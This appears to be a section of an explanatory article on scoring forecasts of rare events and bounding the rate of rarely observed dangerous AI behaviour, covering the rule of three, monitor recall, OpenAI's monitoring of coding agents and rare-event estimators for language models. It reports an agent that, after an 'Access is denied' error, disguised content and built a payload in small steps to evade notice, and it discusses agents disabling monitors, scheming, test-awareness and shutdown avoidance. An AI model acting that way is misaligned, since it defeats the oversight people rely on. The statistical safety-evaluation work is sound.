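The extremist does best on the extreme cases, although it is by far the worst forecaster overall. An outcome in the top 5% usually had noise that pushed it upwards. The average outcome in this group is about 2.06, but the signal explains only a third of that, so the perfect forecast averages about 0.69. The extremist's forecast averages about 3.19, which is closer. When Lerch and colleagues made the noise small enough, the perfect forecaster came first even on the extreme cases, so the dilemma is worst for events that are hard to predict.

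They found the same reversal in forecasts of US economic growth from 1985 to 2011. A model whose parameters could change over time did best over all quarters, but a simpler model looked better when they scored only the quarters with the lowest growth. For inflation, all four models they tested seemed to predict the highest values better a year ahead than in the current quarter, which makes no sense as a measure of skill.

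The public often judges forecasters only by the cases in which the harmful event happened. After a 2009 earthquake killed 309 people in L'Aquila, Italy, a court convicted six scientists and a government official of involuntary manslaughter for failing to warn the public. Italy's Supreme Court acquitted the scientists in 2015 but upheld a reduced sentence for the official. A trial that examines only that earthquake cannot show how often the same signs appeared without an earthquake following.

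Giving harmful cases extra weight causes a milder version of the problem. Suppose an evaluator counts each harmful conversation 100 times. A forecaster who believes that a conversation has a 1.57% chance of harm, or odds of 80 to 5,000, gets the best expected score by multiplying those odds by 100 and reporting 62%. Lerch and colleagues give the general rule that multiplying a proper score by a weight that depends on the outcome makes it improper.

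### Selecting cases by signs known beforehand

Scoring forecasts only inside S avoids the dilemma if the company chose S by topic before it knew which conversations were harmful. S then includes questions about poison from both poisoners and novelists, so a forecaster who exaggerates the risk scores worse on the novelists' questions. A proper score rewards honest forecasts on each conversation separately, and still does so when the evaluator drops conversations for reasons unrelated to their outcomes.

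Lerch and colleagues consider it sound to select cases by the forecasts themselves when checking calibration, for example by collecting all the forecasts of 2% and counting how many of those cases were harmful. But *Evaluation of point forecasts for extreme events using consistent scoring functions* (Taggart, 2021) shows that this method can fail when comparing forecasting systems. In its example, a weather agency compares two systems' forecasts of heavy rain, and system B sees system A's forecast before issuing its own.

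If the agency scores only the hours when at least one system forecasts 20 mm or more, B can add a favourable hour by raising a lower forecast to 20 mm whenever it calculates that 20 mm will probably score better than A's forecast. If the agency selects hours using only A's forecasts, B cannot affect the selection and should report its actual forecast, but A can avoid any comparison by never forecasting more than 19.9 mm. This is another reason to define S by a sign that neither classifier controls.

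### Weighted scoring rules

Statisticians have designed weighted rules that emphasise extreme outcomes and remain proper. One of the best known applies to forecasts of a quantity, such as rainfall or the cost of an incident. For each possible threshold, it calculates the Brier score of the forecast probability that the quantity will be at or below that threshold. The ordinary version, the continuous ranked probability score, adds up these scores over all thresholds. The weighted version adds them up only over the thresholds of interest, such as costs above $1 million. It scores every case, so it still penalises forecasters for predicting expensive incidents that do not happen. In the simulation by Lerch and colleagues, the extremist again came last under this score, at 0.575, against 0.018 for the perfect forecaster and 0.019 for the unconditional one.

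If a conversation is either harmful or harmless, there is only one threshold, and the weighted score is the Brier score. An evaluator can instead give more weight to the probabilities at which a decision changes. The Brier score is a special case of squared error, and Taggart shows how to divide squared error into parts that are each a weighted average of the economic loss from decisions at different thresholds.

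Suppose again that catching a harmful conversation prevents $20,000 of damage. If an investigation costs $80, it is worth doing when the chance of harm exceeds 0.4%. A reviewer who knows only the topic would investigate everything in S and nothing outside it. A reviewer who also knew the verdict would do the same, because unflagged conversations in S have a 0.53% chance of harm and flagged ones outside S have a 0.2% chance. The 14% improvement in the logarithmic score would therefore be worth nothing to the company. If an investigation cost $200, the cutoff would be 1%, and a reviewer who knew the verdict could skip the unflagged conversations in S. This would reduce the total loss relative to perfect decisions from about $1.40 million to $1.11 million.

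Statisticians disagree about whether weighted rules help in comparing forecasts of extremes. Lerch and colleagues doubt it, partly because of the Neyman–Pearson lemma. The lemma implies that if one of two competing forecasts is the true distribution, the most powerful test between them uses the likelihood ratio of all the data, which is equivalent to comparing unweighted logarithmic scores. Their simulations with imperfect forecasts also showed no consistent advantage for weighted scores. When the threshold was so high that few or no observations exceeded it, the forecast that gave extremes the lower probability got the better weighted score, even if it was wrong.

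Holzmann and Klar (2017) reply in *Weighted scoring rules and hypothesis testing* that a weighted rule is meant to ignore mistakes outside the region of interest. In the simulations with imperfect forecasts, both candidates were correct outside that region, so there were no such mistakes to ignore. Holzmann and Klar compared a forecast that was wrong only about low values with one that was wrong only about high values. Unweighted scores favoured neither forecast, but scores weighted towards high values favoured the one that was right about them. For Deutsche Bank's share price, they also found that two models performed about equally well overall, but one was significantly better at predicting losses.

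A company that cares only about severe incidents has a good reason to use a weighted score, but weighting cannot make up for data that contains no severe incidents. Whoever uses the forecasts should choose the weights, as *Locally tail-scale invariant scoring rules for evaluation of extreme value forecasts* (2023) recommends, because a forecaster could choose weights that favor their own forecasts.

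Counting false alarms can change how models rank. Biegert, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?*, tested three AI weather models and a leading physics-based model on record heat, cold and wind in 2022. The physics-based model generally came first when they scored only the records that occurred. At longer lead times, it came last when they used a weighted squared error that also counted false alarms. It predicted heat records 1.5 times as often as they occurred, and 65% of those predictions were wrong. Aurora, one of the AI models, predicted heat records 0.4 times as often as they occurred and missed 73% of them, but 29% of its predictions were wrong.

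Neither ranking is enough to show which model is better. The weighted error is proper for forecasts of an average, but it penalises a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size, and few people who fear a disaster would want that. Biegert and colleagues found that all the models contained roughly the same information about extremes. The rankings differed mainly because some models predicted extremes too often and others too rarely. Recalibrating the forecasts can partly correct this.

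### A classifier's built-in base rate

A classifier that outputs probabilities also learns a base rate from its training data. Suppose a company trains one on representative traffic, where the odds of harm are 1 to 9,999, and flags conversations with a probability above 50%. To reach 50%, a conversation's content must be 9,999 times as likely to appear in a harmful conversation as in a harmless one. If it is only 200 times as likely, the classifier outputs 2% and the company records a negative verdict. The probability may be exactly right, but a reviewer would be wrong to conclude from the verdict that the content wasn't suspicious. The content raised the odds of harm 200-fold, and the verdict is negative only because harm is so rare.

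When the base rate changes after training, an evaluator can correct the output with Bayes' rule:

corrected odds = classifier's odds × (new base odds ÷ training base odds)

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) gives the example of a disease outbreak. The symptoms of each disease stay the same, but one disease is now more common, so the same symptoms should lead to a different diagnosis. Similarly, if harmful conversations became ten times as common but were otherwise the same, a classifier's output of 2% should rise to about 17%. The correction can also lower a probability. A classifier trained on equal numbers of harmful and harmless conversations might output 90%, or odds of 9 to 1. In traffic with base odds of 1 to 9,999, the corrected odds are 9 to 9,999, a probability of 0.09%.

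The correction leaves any other error in the log odds the same size, as *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) points out. A classifier that gives twice the correct odds at one base rate will still give twice the correct odds at another.

The formula also requires that harmful conversations look the same before and after the change, and that harmless ones do too. *Shift Happens* (2021) calls this a prior probability shift and distinguishes it from a covariate shift, in which the mix of cases changes but the probability of harm for a case with given features does not. Restricting to S violates the formula's requirement because the harmless conversations in S are not typical of harmless traffic.

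Suppose the earlier conversation with an output of 2% is in S. The base odds in S are 1 to 62.5, about 160 times the overall odds, so the formula would raise its probability to 76%. But the classifier had already read the conversation, including its topic, so this correction would count the topic twice. The classifier's output was about 200 times the overall odds. Being on a listed topic accounts for a factor of 160, and the rest of the content contributes only 200 ÷ 160, or 1.25. Starting from the odds in S, the correct result is 1.25 ÷ 62.5, which is still 2%.

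Suppose a classifier gives accurate probabilities over all traffic for every combination of features it takes as input. If topic is one of those features, selecting conversations by topic is a covariate shift, so the probabilities need no correction in S. If the warning sign is not an input, as with the account's history, the formula gives the right answer provided that the text is unrelated to that history among harmful conversations and among harmless ones.

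Real classifiers may only partly account for the topic, and their probabilities may be accurate on average but wrong in S. When this happens, neither the original output nor the corrected one is reliable. The company can take checked conversations from S, group them by the classifier's output and count how many in each group are harmful. If 2% of those with an output near 2% are harmful, it can use the output as it stands. But a group of 200 such conversations would contain only about four harmful ones, too few to distinguish a true rate of 2% from 1% or 4%.

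## Dangerous model behaviours that are rarely or never observed

A company may have no confirmed cases of the behaviours that worry safety researchers most, such as an AI agent disabling its own monitor. Having no confirmed cases still puts an upper bound on how common a behaviour can be, but that bound is often much higher than one would expect from the number of runs.

### The rule of three

Suppose a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of runs, and a company watches *n* independent runs without seeing it. The chance of such a record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting that chance to 5% gives the highest rate that the record leaves plausible:

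(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* ≈ −ln(0.05) ÷ *n* ≈ 3 ÷ *n*

The second line holds because ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p* when *p* is small. Statisticians call the result the rule of three. After 10 million runs with no events, the 95% upper bound is 3 in 10 million. If the true rate were higher than that, the company would have had more than a 95% chance of seeing at least one event. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

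The true rate may be far below the bound, or zero. But a rate of 3 in 10 million would produce an average of three events in the next 10 million runs and 300 in the next billion. A clean record is therefore less reassuring for a company whose traffic is growing quickly.

The monitor must also recognise the behaviour when it happens. With a recall of *r*, the chance that a run produces a correct alarm is *pr*, and the same steps give:

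upper bound = 3 ÷ (*nr*)

At 50% recall, 10 million runs without an alarm give an upper bound of 6 in 10 million on the rate of harmful runs. At 1% recall, the bound is 3 in 100,000. If recall is unknown, there is no bound, because a monitor that never raises an alarm would produce the same record even if every run were harmful.

A company can measure recall by planting known examples, and the rule of three then applies to the misses. If the monitor catches all 30 planted cases, its miss rate could still be as high as about 10%, so the company can claim a recall of at least 90%. The bound on the behaviour rises slightly, to 3.3 in 10 million. This assumes that real cases are as easy to recognise as planted ones, which the company cannot check if it has no real cases.

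### Counting opportunities

Most runs give an agent no chance to do anything dangerous. An agent correcting spelling mistakes, for example, cannot disable its monitor without access to the monitor's settings. Suppose only 1 run in 10,000 gives that access. The 10 million runs then contain 1,000 opportunities, and the upper bound per opportunity is 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%. If the classifier's recall is 50%, the bound doubles to 0.6%.

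The bound of 3 in 10 million per run is correct for the work the agents were doing, but it fails when that work changes. If the company later grants broader permissions, so that 1 run in 100 allows the behaviour, the next 10 million runs will contain 100,000 opportunities. At perfect recall, the bound per opportunity allows up to 300 events on average in those runs, while the bound per run gives no more than three.

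Looking only at opportunities is like looking only at the suspicious set S, because the population is smaller and the possible rate of harm is higher. The company should likewise define an opportunity by conditions that exist before the agent acts, such as its permissions. If reviewers counted only the runs in which they thought the agent had considered misbehaving, their judgement of its conduct would affect the denominator.

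A company can also create opportunities by planting the necessary access in test runs. If it sees no event in 3,000 such runs, the bound per opportunity falls to 0.1%. Reaching the same bound with ordinary runs would take 30 million of them. But a model may recognise a test. In the metagaming figures from Williams and colleagues, models reason about oversight far more often in alignment tests than in production, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to real work.

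### When runs resemble each other

The rule of three also requires independent runs. Suppose the 10 million runs come from 10,000 scheduled tasks, each run 1,000 times with nearly identical instructions. A few tasks might provoke the behaviour in 1% of their runs, while the rest never do. A classifier with perfect recall would almost certainly detect the behaviour at least once in 1,000 runs of any such task, so the effective sample size is the 10,000 tasks.

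By the rule of three, up to 3 in 10,000 tasks could provoke the behaviour. If each does so in 1% of runs, and the company replaces its tasks with new ones of the same sort, the behaviour could occur in up to 0.03% × 1% of runs, or 3 in a million. This is ten times the bound for independent runs, which is 3 in 10 million. If a provoking task triggered the behaviour every time, the bound would be 3 in 10,000, a thousand times the bound for independent runs. The bound of 3 in 10 million still holds if the company runs the same 10,000 tasks again under the same conditions, because it has already observed each of them many times.

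All the runs may also come from the same model and the same period. A flaw that appears only after a software update, or only when the agent uses a newly connected tool, could be absent from any number of earlier runs.

### OpenAI's monitoring of its coding agents

OpenAI published a record of this kind in March 2026. According to IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026), the company had monitored the coding agents its staff use for five months, covering tens of millions of runs. The monitor, built with GPT-5.4 Thinking, reviews the agent's reasoning and actions within 30 minutes of the end of each run and assigns a severity level. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious behaviour such as coherent scheming. About 1,000 conversations reached a moderate level, many of them because staff were deliberately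 testing the system.

If we take 20 million as a cautious reading of "tens of millions", the rule of three gives a bound of 1.5 in 10 million runs. That bound holds only if the runs are independent and the monitor never misses scheming. OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how often the monitor misses misbehaviour in open-ended real traffic, so the record does not support any particular bound.

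The absence of alerts at the highest level still gives some evidence that scheming is rare. Even a recall of 1% would put its rate below 1.5 in 100,000 runs, if the runs were independent. The moderate alerts show that the monitor raises alarms, but they are weak evidence about its recall for scheming, because an agent that bends a rule to finish its task may do so openly, while a scheming agent has a reason to hide. The highest level would also be empty if the monitor graded a severe incident as moderate and no human reviewer corrected the grade.

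As evidence that the monitor is reliable, OpenAI says it flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported. This measures recall only on incidents that somebody noticed. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents, of which 50 were obvious enough for employees to report. A monitor that flagged all 50 and a tenth of the other 950 would fit OpenAI's claim but have a recall of 14.5%. The comparison would estimate recall for all incidents only if the monitor were just as likely to catch the ones that employees overlooked.

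The number of reports also matters. If employees had reported ten incidents, catching all ten would be compatible with a recall of 74%, even for incidents of that kind. OpenAI adds that the monitor found other cases that would probably have gone unnoticed. Finding them is a practical benefit, and it confirms that employees do not report every incident.

OpenAI also ran tests in which an agent tries to sabotage code changes. Its latest monitor caught every attempt, but the company warns that these tests are easier than real deployment in several respects. They show that the monitor can recognise sabotage, but not how often it would in real deployment.

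In one reported incident, an agent that received an "Access is denied" error tried to disguise suspicious content and to build a payload in small steps, so that no single step looked dangerous, before it switched to a permitted approach. OpenAI found that its instructions to the agent had encouraged this. Rewording them made such incidents less frequent but did not eliminate them. An estimate of how often this behaviour occurs should use the number of runs in which an agent met a restriction as its denominator, and should account for the encouragement shared by all runs under the old wording.

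Less than 0.1% of the traffic had no monitor, which could be almost 20,000 of 20 million runs. Most of this traffic came from custom or local setups, which may differ from the standard ones in ways that affect risk, so the clean record of the monitored runs may not hold for it. The research organisation METR reported in August 2026 that the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that July were running in a cybersecurity evaluation, so they belong to a different population from the coding sessions in the March report.

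### Making rare outputs common

Before deployment, a developer can run a model as often as the budget allows, but sampling until a rare output appears is very expensive. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, calculate that estimating a probability of 1 in a billion with a relative standard error of 10% would take about 100 billion samples.

The alternative is to sample from a modified model that produces the harmful outputs often, and then correct for the modification. Reviewers who oversample suspicious conversations from a log use the same kind of weights, but here the developer generates the cases. Write *p*(*y*) for the probability that the deployed model produces output *y*, *q*(*y*) for the probability that the modified model does, and *h*(*y*) for a label that is 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if it is not. Then:

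probability of harm = Σ *p*(*y*) *h*(*y*) = Σ *q*(*y*) × [*p*(*y*) ÷ *q*(*y*)] × *h*(*y*)

The right-hand side is an average over the modified model's outputs, with each harmful output weighted by *p*(*y*) ÷ *q*(*y*), so the developer can estimate it by sampling from the modified model. The identity holds as long as the modified model can produce every harmful output that the deployed model can.

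In an invented example, a prompt has only two harmful replies, A and B, with a combined probability of 1 in a million. The modified model produces one or the other 20% of the time.

| Reply | Probability, deployed model | Probability, modified model | Weight | Expected number in 1,000 samples | Contribution to the estimate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 0.0000008 | 16% | 0.000005 | 160 | 0.0000008 |
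| B | 0.0000002 | 4% | 0.000005 | 40 | 0.0000002 |

The contributions correctly add up to 1 in a million. A thousand samples from the deployed model would almost certainly contain neither reply.

The method fails if the modified model concentrates on the wrong outputs. Suppose it produces B 20% of the time and A only once in a million. B's weight is now 0.000001 and A's is 0.8. A typical set of 1,000 samples contains about 200 copies of B and no A, and gives an estimate of 2 in 10 million, a fifth of the true value. About once in 1,000 attempts, a single A appears and the estimate is roughly 800 times too high. The average over many attempts is correct, but a developer who makes one attempt will probably get an estimate that is too low. The developer would have little reason to suspect the error, because the sample would contain about 200 harmful outputs with identical weights and no sign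 that A is missing.

One way to build the modified model is activation steering, which changes the model's internal activations in a direction that makes harmful replies more likely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses this method, adjusting the strength of the change and selecting versions close enough to the original to keep the weights stable. A language-model judge then decides which replies are harmful. Yang and colleagues report that this approach needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling when the probability of harm is around 1 in 10,000. They note that it requires examples of the harmful behaviour, which may be hard to obtain for much rarer events.

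### Forecasting from the riskiest queries

These calculations concern one prompt at a time, but a deployed model answers an enormous variety of prompts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), from work at Anthropic, estimates how the risk from the worst prompt grows with the number of prompts. It gives each prompt an elicitation probability, the probability that a reply to it shows the dangerous behaviour. A jailbreak that fails a hundred times may still have an elicitation probability of 1 in 1,000.

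They take the ten highest elicitation probabilities in a small evaluation set and transform each as −ln(−ln *p*). Extreme value theory, the mathematics of the largest values in a sample, suggests that these values should lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of queries needed to find one that high. They fit the line and extend it to larger numbers of queries.

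Suppose the riskiest of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10⁸, and the riskiest of 10,000 has a probability of 1 in 10⁴. Multiplying the number of queries by 100 has halved the exponent. If this pattern continues, the riskiest of a million queries will have a probability of 1 in 10², and a model that had seemed safe would fail about once in every hundred replies to that query.

The main tests covered instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, and Jones and colleagues used 100 to 1,000 of them to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 queries to 90,000, the figure was 86%. *Forecasting rare language model behaviors*, Anthropic's summary for general readers,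 reports the 86% figure.

The forecasts were wrong by 1.7 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 50. If that average and the 72% describe the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average, a factor of about 3,000. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the queries instead of the ten riskiest, did so in 72% of cases, so a developer who fears false reassurance would prefer the first method.

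The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under 100,000 different system prompts (the standing instructions a developer gives a model). The average error in the forecast probability was 0.05, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The advantage was smaller when no prompt in the evaluation set had made the misaligned answer more likely than not, which is when a developer would most need a forecast. In those cases, the errors were 0.14 and 0.18 respectively.

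A model can also be dangerous when no single query is especially risky. If each of 30,000 queries has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a harmful reply, there is a 95% chance of at least one harmful reply, by the same arithmetic as the rule of three. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, with an average error of 1.3 orders of magnitude when forecasting from 1,000 queries.

All of these forecasts depend on the evaluation queries coming from the same distribution as the later ones. The researchers did not test what happens when attackers adapt to the model or customers find new uses for it. They also extrapolated across at most three orders of magnitude, while a developer who tests 1,000 queries and then receives a billion would have to extrapolate across six.

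### Rare-event estimators in 2026

A forecast from the ten riskiest queries depends on measuring their elicitation probabilities accurately. Several methods published in 2026 try to measure very small probabilities directly. To test such a method, researchers need to know the true probability of an event that almost never happens.

Yang and colleagues solve this by choosing events whose probability they can calculate another way. In most of these events, a particular token (a word or piece of a word) appears somewhere in the output. At each step, a language model computes the probability of every possible next token. The researchers add up the target token's probabilities until it first appears, then average these sums over ordinary runs. This gives an accurate reference value even if the token never appears in those runs.

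Their method trains a modified copy of the model to produce the event more often, with a penalty for departing too far from the original. They tested it on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, with 60 events with probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 10 million. With 128 samples per estimate, 95% of the estimates for a typical event were within a factor of about 15 of the reference. Training each copy took a further 38,400 samples. Even including this training, the method needed less than an 800th of the computing that direct sampling would need for events with probabilities between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 10 million.

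For more common events, the training takes more compute than it saves. In one test, the event was three ordinary words appearing in any order, which happened 0.66% of the time. The method needed 256 samples where direct sampling needed 455, but with training included it took about 146 times as much compute.

When Yang and colleagues set the penalty too low, the modified model concentrated on a few versions of the event and the estimated probability was far too low, as in the example where the developer misses reply A. They adjust the penalty automatically by checking how much the weights vary within each batch. This helps, but the check cannot detect outputs that never appear in a batch.

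Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, do not use a trained copy. They repeatedly cut a text at some point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the new version according to a score. Over many steps the texts move towards extreme scores, and the researchers then reweight them. They tested this on a small model trained on children's stories and compared it with 4.2 million direct samples. With about the same number of generated tokens, they could estimate probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling could. They had no reference values for the far tail, where some estimates changed by almost their own size when they doubled the length of the runs. They conclude that the results are probably of the right order of magnitude. When Yang and colleagues applied this sampler to their token events, it was accurate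 for moderately rare ones but found no instances of events rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

Weighted ensemble sampling, a technique from physics, generates every word with the original model and changes only which unfinished replies it continues. In Liu, Didier and colleagues' *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026), the procedure starts many replies with equal weights, pauses at intervals and sorts them into groups. It copies replies in groups that hold few, drops some from groups that hold many, and divides each group's total weight among the replies now in it. The estimate is the total weight of the finished replies that a classifier scores above a threshold. It is correct on average for any grouping, but a poor grouping makes it useless in practice, and with random groups 91% of attempts returned zero.

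In one test, a small story-writing model produced toxic text with a reference probability of 1.24 in 100,000. The best version of the method had an average estimate within 1% of this, compared with errors of 35% for activation steering and about 11% for another method. The experiment can't support percentages this precise. Only 13 of the 1,048,576 direct samples behind the reference were toxic, so the true probability could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 to 2.1 in 100,000. The 1% error is also for the average of 40 attempts, and their spread was larger than the estimate itself.

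The results are clearer for the case where a developer widens the definition of harm after collecting the samples. Liu and colleagues first set a toxicity threshold of 5, then reused the same samples to estimate how often the score exceeded lower thresholds. The table gives events per 100,000 stories.

| Method | Threshold 5 | Threshold 4.5 | Threshold 4 | Threshold 3 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Direct sampling (reference) | 4.4 | 6.6 | 12.2 | 28.9 |
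| Activation steering | 4.5 | 5.3 | 7.8 | 12.1 |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 4.7 | 5.5 | 7.7 | 11.3 |
| Weighted ensemble, one version | 4.2 | 6.8 | 12.1 | 28.5 |

The second and third methods had concentrated on stories that crossed the original threshold, so they produced too few milder stories and missed about 60% of the wider event. A developer using either method would need to collect new samples after changing a harm policy.

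Other work uses random prompts. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study how often a random input makes a small model choose a particular next token. They estimate reference probabilities between 1 in a billion and 1 in 100,000 from about 4.3 billion random inputs. An event with a probability of 1 in a billion would appear only about four times in a sample that size.

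Methods that search through possible inputs often found none that triggered the rarest events, and so estimated their probability as zero. A method that mixes parts of the model's internal activations as if they were independent systematically overestimated the probabilities. The researchers' own method, which samples from a distribution fitted to those activations, was closer to the truth on average, but its estimates were more scattered. Some were far too low because the tails of the fitted distribution were wrong.

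The ranking of the methods depended on the scoring rule. The researchers' method usually ranked first when overestimates and underestimates were penalised about equally, but the method with the upward bias ranked first when underestimates were penalised much more. Similarly, in the disagreement over weather forecasts, counting false alarms changed the ranking of the models. Parulekar and Liu propose a proper score that stays finite when an estimate is zero and has a setting for how heavily to penalise underestimates, so evaluators have to state that preference openly.

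### How often the classifier fires

All of these methods estimate how often an automatic test gives a positive result. That frequency includes harmless replies that the test flags and omits harmful ones that it misses, the same errors that occur when reviewers mislabel conversations.

Suppose 1 reply in a million is harmful, and the test flags every harmful reply but also 1 in 100,000 harmless ones. The test then flags about 11 replies per million, so the estimated risk will be about eleven times the true risk, even with a perfect sampler. Drawing more samples will make the estimate more precise but will not correct this error. If the test misses a kind of harm altogether, those replies add nothing to the estimate, whatever their weights.

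The tests in these studies are often crude measures of harm. For some measurements, Jones and colleagues count a reply as useful to an attacker if it contains a keyword, such as "bleach" for chlorine gas. This would count a safety warning about bleach and miss instructions that avoid the word. Their main measure is the probability of one specific sentence, so it misses the same information in any other wording. They chose it because it takes little enough computation for them to check their forecasts. That is reasonable for testing a forecasting method, but the measure does not give the probability that a user obtains dangerous instructions.

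Searching for extreme scores can also turn up outputs that score highly without having the property the test is meant to measure. Dorman and colleagues looked for stories that were too hard for children, using a readability formula that gives longer words higher scores. Many of the highest-scoring texts were repetitive nonsense, including one about a character whose name begins "Trurururu" and keeps repeating the same syllable. The formula worked as designed, but it scored these texts highly for their long words even though the prose was not advanced.

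People can read the flagged outputs and remove the false positives, provided they keep each output's weight. Suppose that 1,000 samples from a modified model include 200 flagged replies, of which people judge 180 to be harmful and 20 harmless. Precision on these samples is 90%. But if the modification made the harmful replies a million times more common and the false positives only 10,000 times more common, each harmful reply has a weight of 0.000001 and each false positive 0.0001. The harmful replies then have a total weight of 0.00018 and the false positives 0.002. On the deployed model's own outputs, only about 8% of flags would be correct, and removing the false positives would lower the estimated rate of harm from 2.2 in a million to 0.18 in a million.
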